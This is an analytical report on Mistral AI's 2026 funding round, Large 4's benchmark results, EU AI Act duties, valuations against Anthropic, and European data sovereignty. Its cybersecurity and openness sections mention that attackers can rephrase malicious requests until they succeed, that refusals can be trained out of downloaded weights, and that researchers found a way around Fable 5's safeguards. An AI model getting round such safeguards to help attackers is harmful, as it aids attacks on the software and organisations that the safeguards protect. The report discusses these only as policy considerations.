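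Training for two months on 3,800 chips takes about 5.5 million chip-hours. At €3 per chip-hour, that costs about €16 million, or half a percent of the round, excluding experiments, data and salaries. The most expensive American runs cost around 26 times as much, which is the best technical argument for giving Mistral more money. But 3,800 chips is only about a fifth of the 18,000 announced for its main training cluster. Unless customers and experiments were using the rest, something other than a shortage of chips was holding Mistral back.

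### Large 4 against the Chinese open-weight models

Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding when it released the weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands, Large 4 scored 41%, against 40% for GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and 31% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures how often a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek 19.3%, a difference of about half a task out of 132.

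Mistral also published blind comparisons by the data company Surge AI. Graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64% of prompts and to DeepSeek's on 56%. These leads are more convincing than a lead of half a task, although Mistral chose which comparisons to publish.

Independent tests of general ability are less favourable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. KIberblick reports that the released version of Large 4 scored 26, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 (both 32) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (30). Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, which Mistral hosts.

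Mistral's lead in coding may not have lasted long either. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had already scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 4 November.

Large 4 has a better claim to be the strongest open-weight model from outside China, and Maier accepts that it is. But whether it was "significantly outperforming" every American open-weight model, as Mistral claimed in October, depends on the test. The preview scored 25 on the new index, level with Meta's Muse Spark Open, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written summary of an ActuIA article. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Muse Spark Open scores only 6% in Mistral's chart.

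### Large 4 against the closed American models

The gap to the best American models is far larger. The table gives scores on version 5 of the index at the end of October and the average cost per task. "Effort" is how long the model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Closed | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Closed | 57 | $6.24 |
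| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | Closed | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | Closed | 35 | $0.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum | Downloadable | 32 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3, maximum | Downloadable | 32 | $5.01 |
| Mistral Large 4, high | Downloadable | 26 | $2.06 |
| Mistral Large 4, medium | Downloadable | 23 | $1.41 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day after the launch, with a score of 59. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36, more than any model whose weights were available.

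Large 4 compares even worse on cost than on scores. GPT-6.1 Sol scored more than twice as high for about 60% of the cost, and Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort beat Large 4 for less than half the cost. A customer who is happy to use American servers therefore has little reason to choose Large 4 on general quality or price, even though Mistral roughly halved its prices after the preview. Its natural buyers are organisations that want to run a model themselves or that worry about losing access to closed models. Mistral is pitching it to them, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

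The single figure of 26 combines scores that differ in ways that matter to those buyers. Large 4 scored about 41 out of 100 on the index's office-work tests, 32 on general knowledge, 19 on coding and 13 on science. A bank that wants to process documents doesn't need a model that can solve research problems in physics. It may also care about European languages, which none of the nine tests specifically measures, although Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages. A Polish ministry would learn more from trying Large 4 and its rivals on a few hundred of its own documents than from either company's chart.

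### How the comparisons mislead

The preview's score on the index fell from 38 in early October to 25 at the end of the month because the index moved from version 4.3.2 to version 5, which has harder tests. On the older version, the preview was only one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so an article from early October could make Mistral look closer to its rivals than an equally accurate one from November.

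The change also affected some models much more than others. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, according to Le Fil IA, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, so developers can't train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Another is that the new tests are harder and weaker models fail more of them, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

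A model's score on the same benchmark can vary with how the test is run. Coding models work inside a harness, a program that shows them files and runs their commands. In Mistral's chart, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3% on FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis tested the same model with its own harness at maximum effort and got 28%. That difference of about 9 points is more than 20 times Mistral's lead over DeepSeek in the chart.

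The same problem affects Large 4's results. Version 5's coding score weights FrontierCode at 60% and Terminal-Bench at 40%. Mistral's figures of 19.7% and 41% would give a score of about 28, but Large 4 got 19. Comparing Mistral's 19.7% with the 46% that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Opus 5.5 therefore means comparing two set-ups as well as two models.

The Coding Agent Index probably changed between Mistral's preview and its released model, so the two scores don't show that three weeks of training made the model worse at coding. In October Mistral reported 49.8% for the preview on the index, which is the plain average of three tests. It reported 48% for the released model, even though the score on one of those tests, Terminal-Bench, had risen from 28% to 41%. If the index hadn't changed, the average of the other two would have had to fall from about 61% to 52%.

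A model's rank depends on which entries are included. 蕃新聞 ranked the preview 64th of 225 models, while Maier ranked the released version tenth of 23. Artificial Analysis lists the same model separately at different effort settings, so one strong rival can take up several places above Mistral.

### Catching up within months

On 8 October, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants, as reported in Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He called Large 4 a technological leap and promised much better mathematics in the coming months.

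Large 4 scores 26 on the current index, a large improvement on the 5 scored by Mistral's next-best model, Medium 3.5, according to Artificial Analysis. But the leaders are 33 points above Large 4, a gap more than one and a half times the size of that improvement. The three weeks of extra training before the release raised Large 4's score by only one point, despite the large gain on Terminal-Bench.

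Critics acknowledge the improvement but don't accept that Mistral is about to catch up. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) judged that the preview came close to the Chinese models but couldn't rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Maier calls it "mid-pack".

Some evidence does support Mensch. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open-weight developers matched the closed model that started each generation in half the time they had needed for the previous one. Copying a method that is known to work costs less than inventing it, and later developers can also train on the leader's outputs.

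But a model that matches an earlier closed model can still trail the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures a model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on an older version of the index, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The best closed model had meanwhile reached 60. A company can stay a few months behind for years if its rivals keep improving as fast as it does.

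If Mensch meant that Mistral will soon have a model as good as this autumn's American ones, he could be right, though "a few months" is optimistic for a company that also trails the Chinese developers. If he meant that Mistral will catch up with the models the Americans have by then, little in the results supports him. The new money makes the first outcome more likely, because about 5% of the round would pay for a training run ten times as expensive as Large 4's. A fair test would compare Mistral's best model with the American leaders in April 2027, using the same version of the same index, with costs listed beside the scores.

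### Cybersecurity abilities and safeguards

Mistral promotes Large 4 most strongly for cybersecurity, where its risks are also clearest. In one test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4's preview scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task, so the scores depend on whether a model attempts it as well as on its skill.

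Large 4 scored 51% on the broader Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, while Mistral's own chart shows DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. 蕃新聞 reported that Mensch said Large 4 beat Chinese models on certain measures, especially in cybersecurity. That is true of the 82% test but not of the index as a whole.

Security teams have a good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse. They often have to reproduce a flaw to prove it is real before anyone will fix it, and a closed model may block that work or become unavailable during an attack. But attackers also start by reproducing flaws, so a model that doesn't refuse could help them too.

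Before releasing the weights, Mistral let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with weaker restrictions. It then reported that the released version refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public tests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. The model still complied with about one malicious request in 30, and a real attacker can rephrase a request until it works.

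Mistral also disclosed that it had seen some cyber misuse during the preview and said it would tighten the safeguards in the coming months, but it still released the weights. People who use Large 4 on Mistral's servers will get the tighter safeguards automatically, while those who run their own copies will get them only if they install a new version.

In the same France Inter interview, Mensch played down the apocalyptic risks of AI, according to Journal du Net. The term usually covers scenarios such as humans losing control of AI or terrorists using it to kill millions. Someone who doubts these scenarios can still take cyberattacks seriously, and Mistral's testing suggests that the company does. But a developer's view of extreme risks affects which dangers it tests for before releasing a model, and the EU doesn't leave that choice entirely to developers of the most powerful models.

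### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models aren't exempt from these duties.

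Large 4 is probably over the threshold. Each of its training chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision. If 3,800 chips ran for 60 days at a third of that speed, they did about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The total would fall below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than a fifth of their top speed or the training was much shorter than reported. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but Large 4's cyber results would make that argument harder.

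Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's 2026 revenue is likely to be about €530 million, which would make its maximum fine about €16 million, roughly what the main training run cost. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. An official or customer could ask Mistral whether it has notified the Commission about Large 4 and whether it will publish the results of its risk assessment.

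### Released weights and the case for openness

A recall order wouldn't achieve much against downloaded weights. They are ordinary files, and anyone who downloaded Large 4 on 29 October can copy it or pass it on. Mistral could delete the copy on its website and sue someone who broke the licence, if it could find them, but it can't switch off a model running on somebody else's machines. People can also train the refusals out of a downloaded model, as Maier points out, and the 96.6% figure doesn't measure how easily they can do so.

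Most amateurs can't run Large 4 at home because it needs eight expensive chips, but they can rent them. Even at €6 an hour each, twice the price used above, the eight chips would cost €48 an hour.

Large 4's licence is more open than many people expected, because it lets a company of any size run the model, modify it or build it into a product without paying. Mistral's stricter licence for another model excludes large companies. The main exception for Large 4 is that businesses selling access to models as a service need Mistral's permission for any commercial use. Mistral can therefore profit from hosting Z.ai's model while stopping other hosts from doing the same with Large 4. Under the G7's labels, this restriction probably makes Large 4 "Weights Available" rather than "Open Weights", and the model is unlikely to qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

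Open release lets customers keep control of their data and their access to the model, and it lets outside researchers look for faults in the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. Maier gives the example of Open Math OS, a research platform for mathematicians that uses only open models so that its community can inspect them and control its own data. The platform added Large 4 in November.

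Supporters can also argue that releasing Large 4 gave attackers little new, since they could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores higher on the Cyber Index. That defence is reasonable, but it holds only while Mistral is behind. If Mensch is right about catching up, Mistral will soon have to decide whether to release a model with abilities that attackers can't yet download elsewhere.

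## How the round compares with European records and US AI companies

Mistral AI called its September round the largest equity fundraising ever completed by a European technology company. That was probably true, on the most sensible definition, until ten weeks later. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026), a London company that uses AI to design medicines, announced a $5 billion Series C. That is about €4.3 billion at the exchange rate on the day of Mistral's round, 43% more than Mistral raised.

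### Which deals count

The fairest comparison is with other single sales of new shares by private companies headquartered in Europe. That excludes loans and sales of existing shares, which often appear in rankings of funding rounds, including Tech.eu's *Trends*. *Trends* supplies most of the larger amounts below, and Tech.eu's *Companies* supplies several of the dates.

| Company | Date | Amount | Kind of deal | New equity in a private company? |
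|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, UK | September 2023 | €4.7 billion | Stock-market listing | No |
| Northvolt, Sweden | January 2024 | €4.6 billion ($5 billion) | Loan | No |
| Automotive Cells Company, France | February 2024 | €4.4 billion | Debt | No |
| Isomorphic Labs, UK | November 2026 | €4.3 billion ($5 billion) | Series C | Yes |
| DAZN, UK | February 2022 | €3.8 billion | Probably loans turned into shares | Doubtful |
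| Mistral, France | September 2026 | €3 billion | Series D | Yes |
| Visma, Norway | Not given | €3 billion | Probably existing shares | Probably not |
| Revolut, UK | November 2025 | €2.6 billion | At least partly existing shares | Not all of it |
| Isomorphic Labs, UK | May 2026 | €1.8 billion ($2.1 billion) | Series B | Yes |
| Nscale, UK | March 2026 | €1.7 billion ($2 billion) | Series C | Yes |
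| Wayve, UK | Early 2026 | €1 billion ($1.2 billion) | Funding round | Yes |

Arm, the chip designer, received none of the €4.7 billion, because its Japanese owner, SoftBank, sold all the shares in the listing. Northvolt, a battery maker that has since gone bankrupt, borrowed its $5 billion. (Sifted gives the loan as both €5 billion and $5 billion, but the dollar figure fits Tech.eu's €4.6 billion.) Northvolt also sold a lot of shares over the years, but none of those sales is among Tech.eu's 15 largest deals. The smallest deal on that list is €2.3 billion, so any Northvolt share sale in Tech.eu's data was well below Mistral's €3 billion.

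DAZN, a sports streaming company, is harder to rule out because it was private in February 2022 and its €3.8 billion deal was larger than Mistral's round. Tech.eu files the deal under "Other". It was probably the refinancing in which DAZN's owner, Access Industries, converted its existing loans to the company into shares. If so, DAZN had received and spent much of the money earlier, and no outside investor had to agree to a price. If the deal is counted anyway, Mistral never held the record.

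Like Mistral's round, the deal listed for Visma, a business software company, rounds to €3 billion. Investment firms have repeatedly sold each other stakes in Visma, so little of that money probably reached the company.

Nscale, which builds and rents out AI data centres, has raised more than Mistral's €3 billion only if its debt is counted. Tech.eu lists two Nscale loans, of €3 billion and €2.6 billion. Its largest share sale was its Series C in March, which valued it at $14.6 billion, according to Pipeline Road (2026). Nscale called that the largest equity round ever raised by a European start-up, The Next Web's *Recap* reported. In euros, it was almost exactly the size of Mistral's own Series C six months earlier. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, raised $1.2 billion, according to AI-Radar, far less than Mistral.

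### Doubts about the new record holder

Isomorphic's claim to the record depends on treating it as a European company. *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) describes it as a London firm spun out of Google DeepMind in 2021, while *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) calls it "the Alphabet drug discovery company". Alphabet, Google's parent, also put an undisclosed amount into the $5 billion round. If Alphabet supplied more than about $1.5 billion, Isomorphic raised less from its other investors than Mistral raised in September.

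If Alphabet still controls Isomorphic, a reader who excludes subsidiaries of American groups could therefore reasonably credit Mistral with the record. But "European technology company" usually means a company with its headquarters in Europe. Mistral's own status as European depends on that definition too, since most of the investors who led its rounds are not European.

Mistral's wording, which Orrick repeats, has another weakness, because it also covers listed companies. In 2002 Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, sold its existing shareholders new shares worth about 30 billion kronor, or roughly €3.3 billion at the time. If that counts as an equity fundraising round, Mistral's claim was wrong when it was published.

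| Definition | Largest deal among those above |
|---|---|
| New equity, private company, headquarters in Europe | Isomorphic Labs, €4.3 billion |
| The same, but headquarters in the EU | Mistral, €3 billion |
| The same across Europe, with loans included | Northvolt, €4.6 billion |
| The same across Europe, with stock-market listings included | Arm, €4.7 billion |

Mistral's safest claim is the one in the second row, because Isomorphic and DAZN are in London, and neither the UK nor Norway is in the EU.

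Counting sales of existing shares could put yet another company ahead of Mistral. Revolut, a London company that runs a banking app, completed such a sale in November 2026 at a valuation of $115 billion but didn't disclose how many shares were sold, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Revolut Completed a Secondary Share Sale at a $115 Billion Valuation* (2026). If the sellers sold more than 3% of the company, they received more than Mistral raised. That is quite possible, since Revolut's 2025 sale covered about 4% of the company.

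A quick check of databases can also mislead. PitchBook's *2025 Annual European Venture Report* lists Mistral's Series C as €1.3 billion, the amount ASML alone invested, instead of the announced €1.7 billion. Tech.eu's company list gives Mistral's total funding as €3.5 billion and its last round as March 2026. That total roughly matches the equity and the bank loan up to March, but it leaves out the September funding, which the same site includes in its ranking of deals.

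Mistral's record round does not show that European start-ups in general were raising money easily. By Tech.eu's count, they raised €19 billion of equity in 745 recorded rounds in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter of 2021 they had raised €36 billion in 1,591 rounds. Mistral accounted for about 16% of the 2026 money. The total for November 2026 nearly doubled to €11.9 billion, but the number of deals fell, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026). Isomorphic alone made up more than a third of that month's total.

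### Europe's second most valuable private technology company

Landauro and Howcroft of Reuters quote Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, as saying that Mistral is Europe's second-highest-valued private technology group. Bergqvist has an obvious interest in a high ranking, but news reports credit the statement to Reuters itself.

He was probably right in September. Revolut was clearly first. Reuters' *Revolut starts share sale at $115 billion valuation, source says* reported the price in July, and Tech.eu's *Revolut confirms $115BN valuation, after completing secondary sale* (2026) reported the final figure in November. Revolut's $115 billion is 4.7 times Mistral's valuation of about $24.4 billion. Second place was much closer. Investors valued Visma at about €19 billion in 2023, which is less than Mistral's €21 billion but more than Mistral's €18 billion valuation before the new investment.

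By early December Mistral had probably fallen to third. Isomorphic didn't disclose its valuation, but Dina cites an earlier Bloomberg report that the round would value it at about $50 billion. Even at half that, it would be worth slightly more than Mistral. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that PitchBook counts as Maltese, may also be worth more than Mistral, though few people would think of it as a European company. The ranking covers only private companies, and listed ones such as ASML and the German software company SAP are worth several times as much as Mistral.

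### The gap with Anthropic and OpenAI

In September Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, nearly 40 times Mistral's, and OpenAI's at $852 billion, about 35 times Mistral's. Anthropic and OpenAI were also private at the time, so all three valuations came from negotiations with investors.

Anthropic has since listed its shares. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, at around $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If the number of shares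 hasn't changed, Anthropic was then worth about $2.17 trillion.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | Compared with Mistral's latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 13 times |
| September 2026 | $965 billion | 40 times |
| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | 61 times |
| 19 November 2026, end of first day | $1.75 trillion | 72 times |
| 4 December 2026 | $2.17 trillion | 89 times |

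The last three rows compare a newer price with Mistral's price from September. There have been no public negotiations over Mistral's shares since then, and investors who now pay more than twice as much for Anthropic might pay more for Mistral too. At the December price, a move of just over 1% in Anthropic's shares changes its value by as much as Mistral's entire valuation. Anthropic's valuation rose from 61 to 89 times Mistral's in about two weeks without any news about Mistral, so a journalist who quotes the multiple should give the date.

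The amounts raised differ almost as much as the valuations. Anthropic's listing raised 23 times as much as Mistral's round. Electron Libre's *Mistral raises €3 billion and puts Europe back on the AI map* says OpenAI has raised more than 120 billion and Anthropic more than 60 billion before its listing, presumably in dollars. It places Mistral in "the third division".

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is a closer comparison. It raised more than $7 billion in a single round, according to Electron Libre, about twice Mistral's $3.5 billion, but the size of a round doesn't establish what a company is worth. Two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their market valuations are public.

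### Price compared with revenue

Dividing a company's value by its revenue shows roughly how much investors pay for each dollar of sales. Mistral's $24.4 billion valuation is about 24 times the $1 billion of ARR it hopes to reach by the end of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, as Nolan reported from its stock-market filing. Its first-day value is about 26 times the $68 billion that four such quarters would bring in.

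The two ratios are almost the same, but they use different kinds of revenue. Anthropic had already earned its $17 billion, and American securities law penalises companies that misstate such figures in a filing. Mistral's $1 billion is a target. If Mistral ends the year at $800 million, its ratio would be about 31. Mistral could also reach the target by starting one large contract in December, before earning much from it.

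Comparing both companies on the same basis is fairer, but it requires some estimates. Steady growth towards the target would have put Mistral's ARR at about $760 million in September and its revenue for the year at about $620 million. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies about $33 billion for the first nine months. If it grows by another 25% in the fourth quarter, that quarter's revenue would be about $21 billion.

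| Revenue used | Mistral at its September price | Anthropic on 19 November | Anthropic on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate in the third quarter | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| Yearly rate in the fourth quarter | 24 | 21 | 26 |
| Whole of 2026 | 39 | 32 | 40 |

(Mistral's figure in the middle row uses its target for the end of December, which flatters it a little.)

On every measure, investors paid about as much for a dollar of Mistral's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's, or somewhat more at the first-day price. Anthropic's higher value therefore comes almost entirely from its higher sales. On these estimates, Anthropic's 2026 revenue is about 88 times Mistral's, and its value on 4 December was 89 times Mistral's.

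Anthropic's history supports the same conclusion. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so its $183 billion valuation that September was about 33 times its annualized revenue. Over the next year its revenue grew twelvefold, while its value on the first day of trading was less than ten times that valuation. Anthropic became more valuable because its sales grew, even though investors paid less for each dollar of sales.

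Mistral's ratio is similar to Anthropic's, but €21 billion still looks generous by this comparison. An investor would normally pay less per dollar of sales for a company that grows more slowly and loses more relative to revenue. If Mistral meets its target, its ARR will have grown by about 30% a quarter during 2026, while Anthropic grew by 47% in a quarter that counted as a slowdown. Anthropic's operating loss in that quarter was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, while Mistral's loss in 2026 may well be larger than its revenue.

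Mistral could triple its annual sales by adding $2 billion, whereas Anthropic would need to add more than $130 billion. The September investors may also have received protections that buyers of Anthropic's listed shares don't get.

A September investor might instead have compared Mistral with Anthropic's private valuation. That valuation, $965 billion, was 14 times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, less than half Mistral's ratio. But it probably dated from a funding round in May, when Anthropic's revenue was much lower, so the comparison is unfair to Mistral.

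Ratios based on last year's revenue are the least useful for companies that grow this fast. HedgeCo.Net puts Revolut's $115 billion valuation at about 19 times its 2025 revenue of $6 billion. Mistral's 2025 revenue was perhaps $115 million, which would make its ratio more than 200. Revolut looks cheaper on almost any measure, and it made a pre-tax profit of $2.3 billion in 2025. But much of the difference between the two ratios comes from Mistral's faster growth. Revolut's revenue grew by 46% that year, while Mistral's was multiplying.

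### Why Anthropic sells so much more

Even if revenue explains the gap, the difference in revenue still needs explaining. The usual candidates are better models, more computing capacity and easier access to capital at home.

Model quality is probably the most important difference. The best American models score more than twice as high as Mistral Large 4 on the main independent index. Mistral instead offers customers control over a model and its data, but only some of them need it.

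Scores can't fully explain the differences in valuation, though. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were only a point apart on the index at the end of October, yet Anthropic's market value on 4 December was two and a half times OpenAI's last reported valuation. Part of that difference arises because OpenAI's valuation is older. The rest must come from things the index doesn't measure, such as who the customers are and how fast sales are growing.

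Computing capacity limits how much Mistral can sell from its own servers. Mensch gave the French parliamentary inquiry the example of a one-gigawatt site that earns $20 billion a year. At that rate, Mistral's 44 megawatts near Paris could bring in at most about $0.9 billion a year, even if it did no training there. Earning Anthropic's $68 billion would take about 3.4 gigawatts. The limit doesn't apply to licences, but it means Mistral couldn't match Anthropic's hosted sales next year even with an equally good model.

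It is less clear that a shortage of chips caused the gap. Mistral trained Large 4 on only about a fifth of the chips announced for its main cluster. Large amounts of computing capacity also tend to go to companies that already have the sales to pay for them. Nscale has built its business in Europe, where Mistral is looking for capacity, but Anthropic was able to sign a $45 billion contract with it.

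The argument about home capital is the one behind the Scaleup Europe Fund. Fundraising is on a much larger scale in the US. The investment firm Atomico puts total investment in European start-ups at $81 billion in its latest report, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026). Anthropic raised about the same amount in a single share sale.

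But Mistral's investors are paying at least as much for each dollar of revenue as Anthropic's are, which suggests that a lack of European capital isn't holding down Mistral's price today. It hasn't held back London's two most valuable start-ups, Revolut and Isomorphic, either. American firms led or co-led the latest deals at both, and more investors wanted to buy into Isomorphic than it had room for, although none of its drugs had reached human trials. A European company that investors want can evidently raise billions, though much of the money comes from the United States.

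The argument is stronger for Mistral's early years. Before September it had raised about €2.8 billion of equity, a small fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI had raised. With several times that amount in 2024, it might have trained better models sooner and won customers who now use Claude or ChatGPT. Comparing today's ratios can't rule this out, because any lost sales would already have reduced Mistral's revenue.

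DeepSeek is a useful check on this explanation, because money alone didn't decide whether it or Mistral had the better model. DeepSeek's open models overtook Mistral's in the winter of 2024 to 2025. At that point DeepSeek had not raised money from outside investors (the $7 billion came later) and relied on the Chinese hedge fund that founded it. Mistral had already raised about a billion euros.

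## How much independence the round gives Europe

Mistral's models could be useful to Europe even if they never match the American ones, as long as they stay available when the American ones don't. Bergqvist made this argument on the day of the round, telling Landauro and Howcroft that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions". Three months earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, though Bergqvist didn't name the company.

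### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans.

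The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the order in a letter. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick gave no reason. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

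Four members of Congress who questioned the decision understood it to be an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that its product now needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the letter had needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). He added that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The US government could therefore do the same to another company within a day.

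Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public had been without it for 19 days. S&P Global's statement that the government "partially reversed" the restriction fits the limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, but not the withdrawal of controls on 30 June.

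The practical damage in Europe was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. For most customers, the easiest replacement was therefore another American model.

European officials were alarmed that the US could cut off access at all. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). If that means running Anthropic's models in European data centres, it wouldn't have helped in June, because Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports and transfers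 within a foreign country.

### Control over data

Mistral AI defines sovereignty as control over data, models, compute and systems in production. For each, a customer can ask who could cut off access, how, and how quickly.

An organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own servers can keep all its data there. If it uses Mistral's servers, the web address its software connects to determines where Mistral may process its data. Mistral doesn't promise any particular location for requests sent to its default address, according to its *Regional inference*. Customers that use the EU address pay 10% more for tokens, and Mistral processes their requests in the EU or in EFTA countries, which include Norway and Switzerland.

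Even then, some data can leave the region. Mistral may handle account settings, access keys, billing and usage statistics elsewhere. The regional guarantee also lapses if a customer needs a feature that the EU address doesn't support, such as agents or stored files. And Mistral makes an exception for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subprocessors, the outside companies that handle data on its behalf.

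Customers have little say over who those companies are. Under Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), in the version of 12 March, customers authorise subprocessors in general and have ten days to object to a new one, on data-protection grounds only. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract. (Mistral has had a newer version in force since 27 July, so customers should check the current terms.)

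Until February 2025, Mistral allowed Google's cloud to process its customers' personal data only in Ireland. That month it added the United States (Schneider, 2025, *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*). It also narrowed its promise to tell customers about "any changes" to its subprocessors to cover only additions and replacements, so it no longer had to notify them when an existing subprocessor sent data to a new country.

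American subprocessors are a risk even if they keep the data in Europe, because US courts can order companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad. An official could easily miss this after reading Mistral's help page *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?*, which begins by saying that data is hosted in the EU by default. It also says that some features send data elsewhere temporarily, and that enterprise customers can have some of these features turned off. A ministry should ask for them to be turned off before it signs.

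### Control over models and working systems

If a ministry runs a model on its own servers, no government can recall it by writing to the developer, the way Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. A ministry can more easily lose access to a model that another company hosts. Mistral itself stopped offering Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seven weeks after introducing it, though it had a newer version ready.

Downloaded models become outdated, however. Mistral already keeps some of its models closed, and nothing published about the round requires it to release the weights of its next model. A ministry that depends on Large 4 can keep its copy of that 2026 model permanently, but it has no right to download a successor in 2028.

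Mistral's fourth test is that systems in production are "fully controllable and auditable". An organisation that runs a system on its own servers can log every request and decide when to change versions. A customer of the hosted service has weaker rights. Under the March terms, it may inspect Mistral's sites at most once a year, and only if documents haven't answered its questions. It must give 90 days' notice, pay for the inspection and use an auditor chosen jointly with Mistral.

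Some customers also lose control through their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the June order could especially affect companies whose systems switch automatically to the newest model. These companies could have been using Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. With any supplier, companies can avoid this by choosing a fixed version and testing a replacement in advance.

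### Control over compute

Mistral's data centres run on Nvidia chips. US export law covers those chips even though they are made in Taiwan, and even if a French company owns them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after the round. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). France and Sweden, where Mistral is building, aren't on the list, but the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

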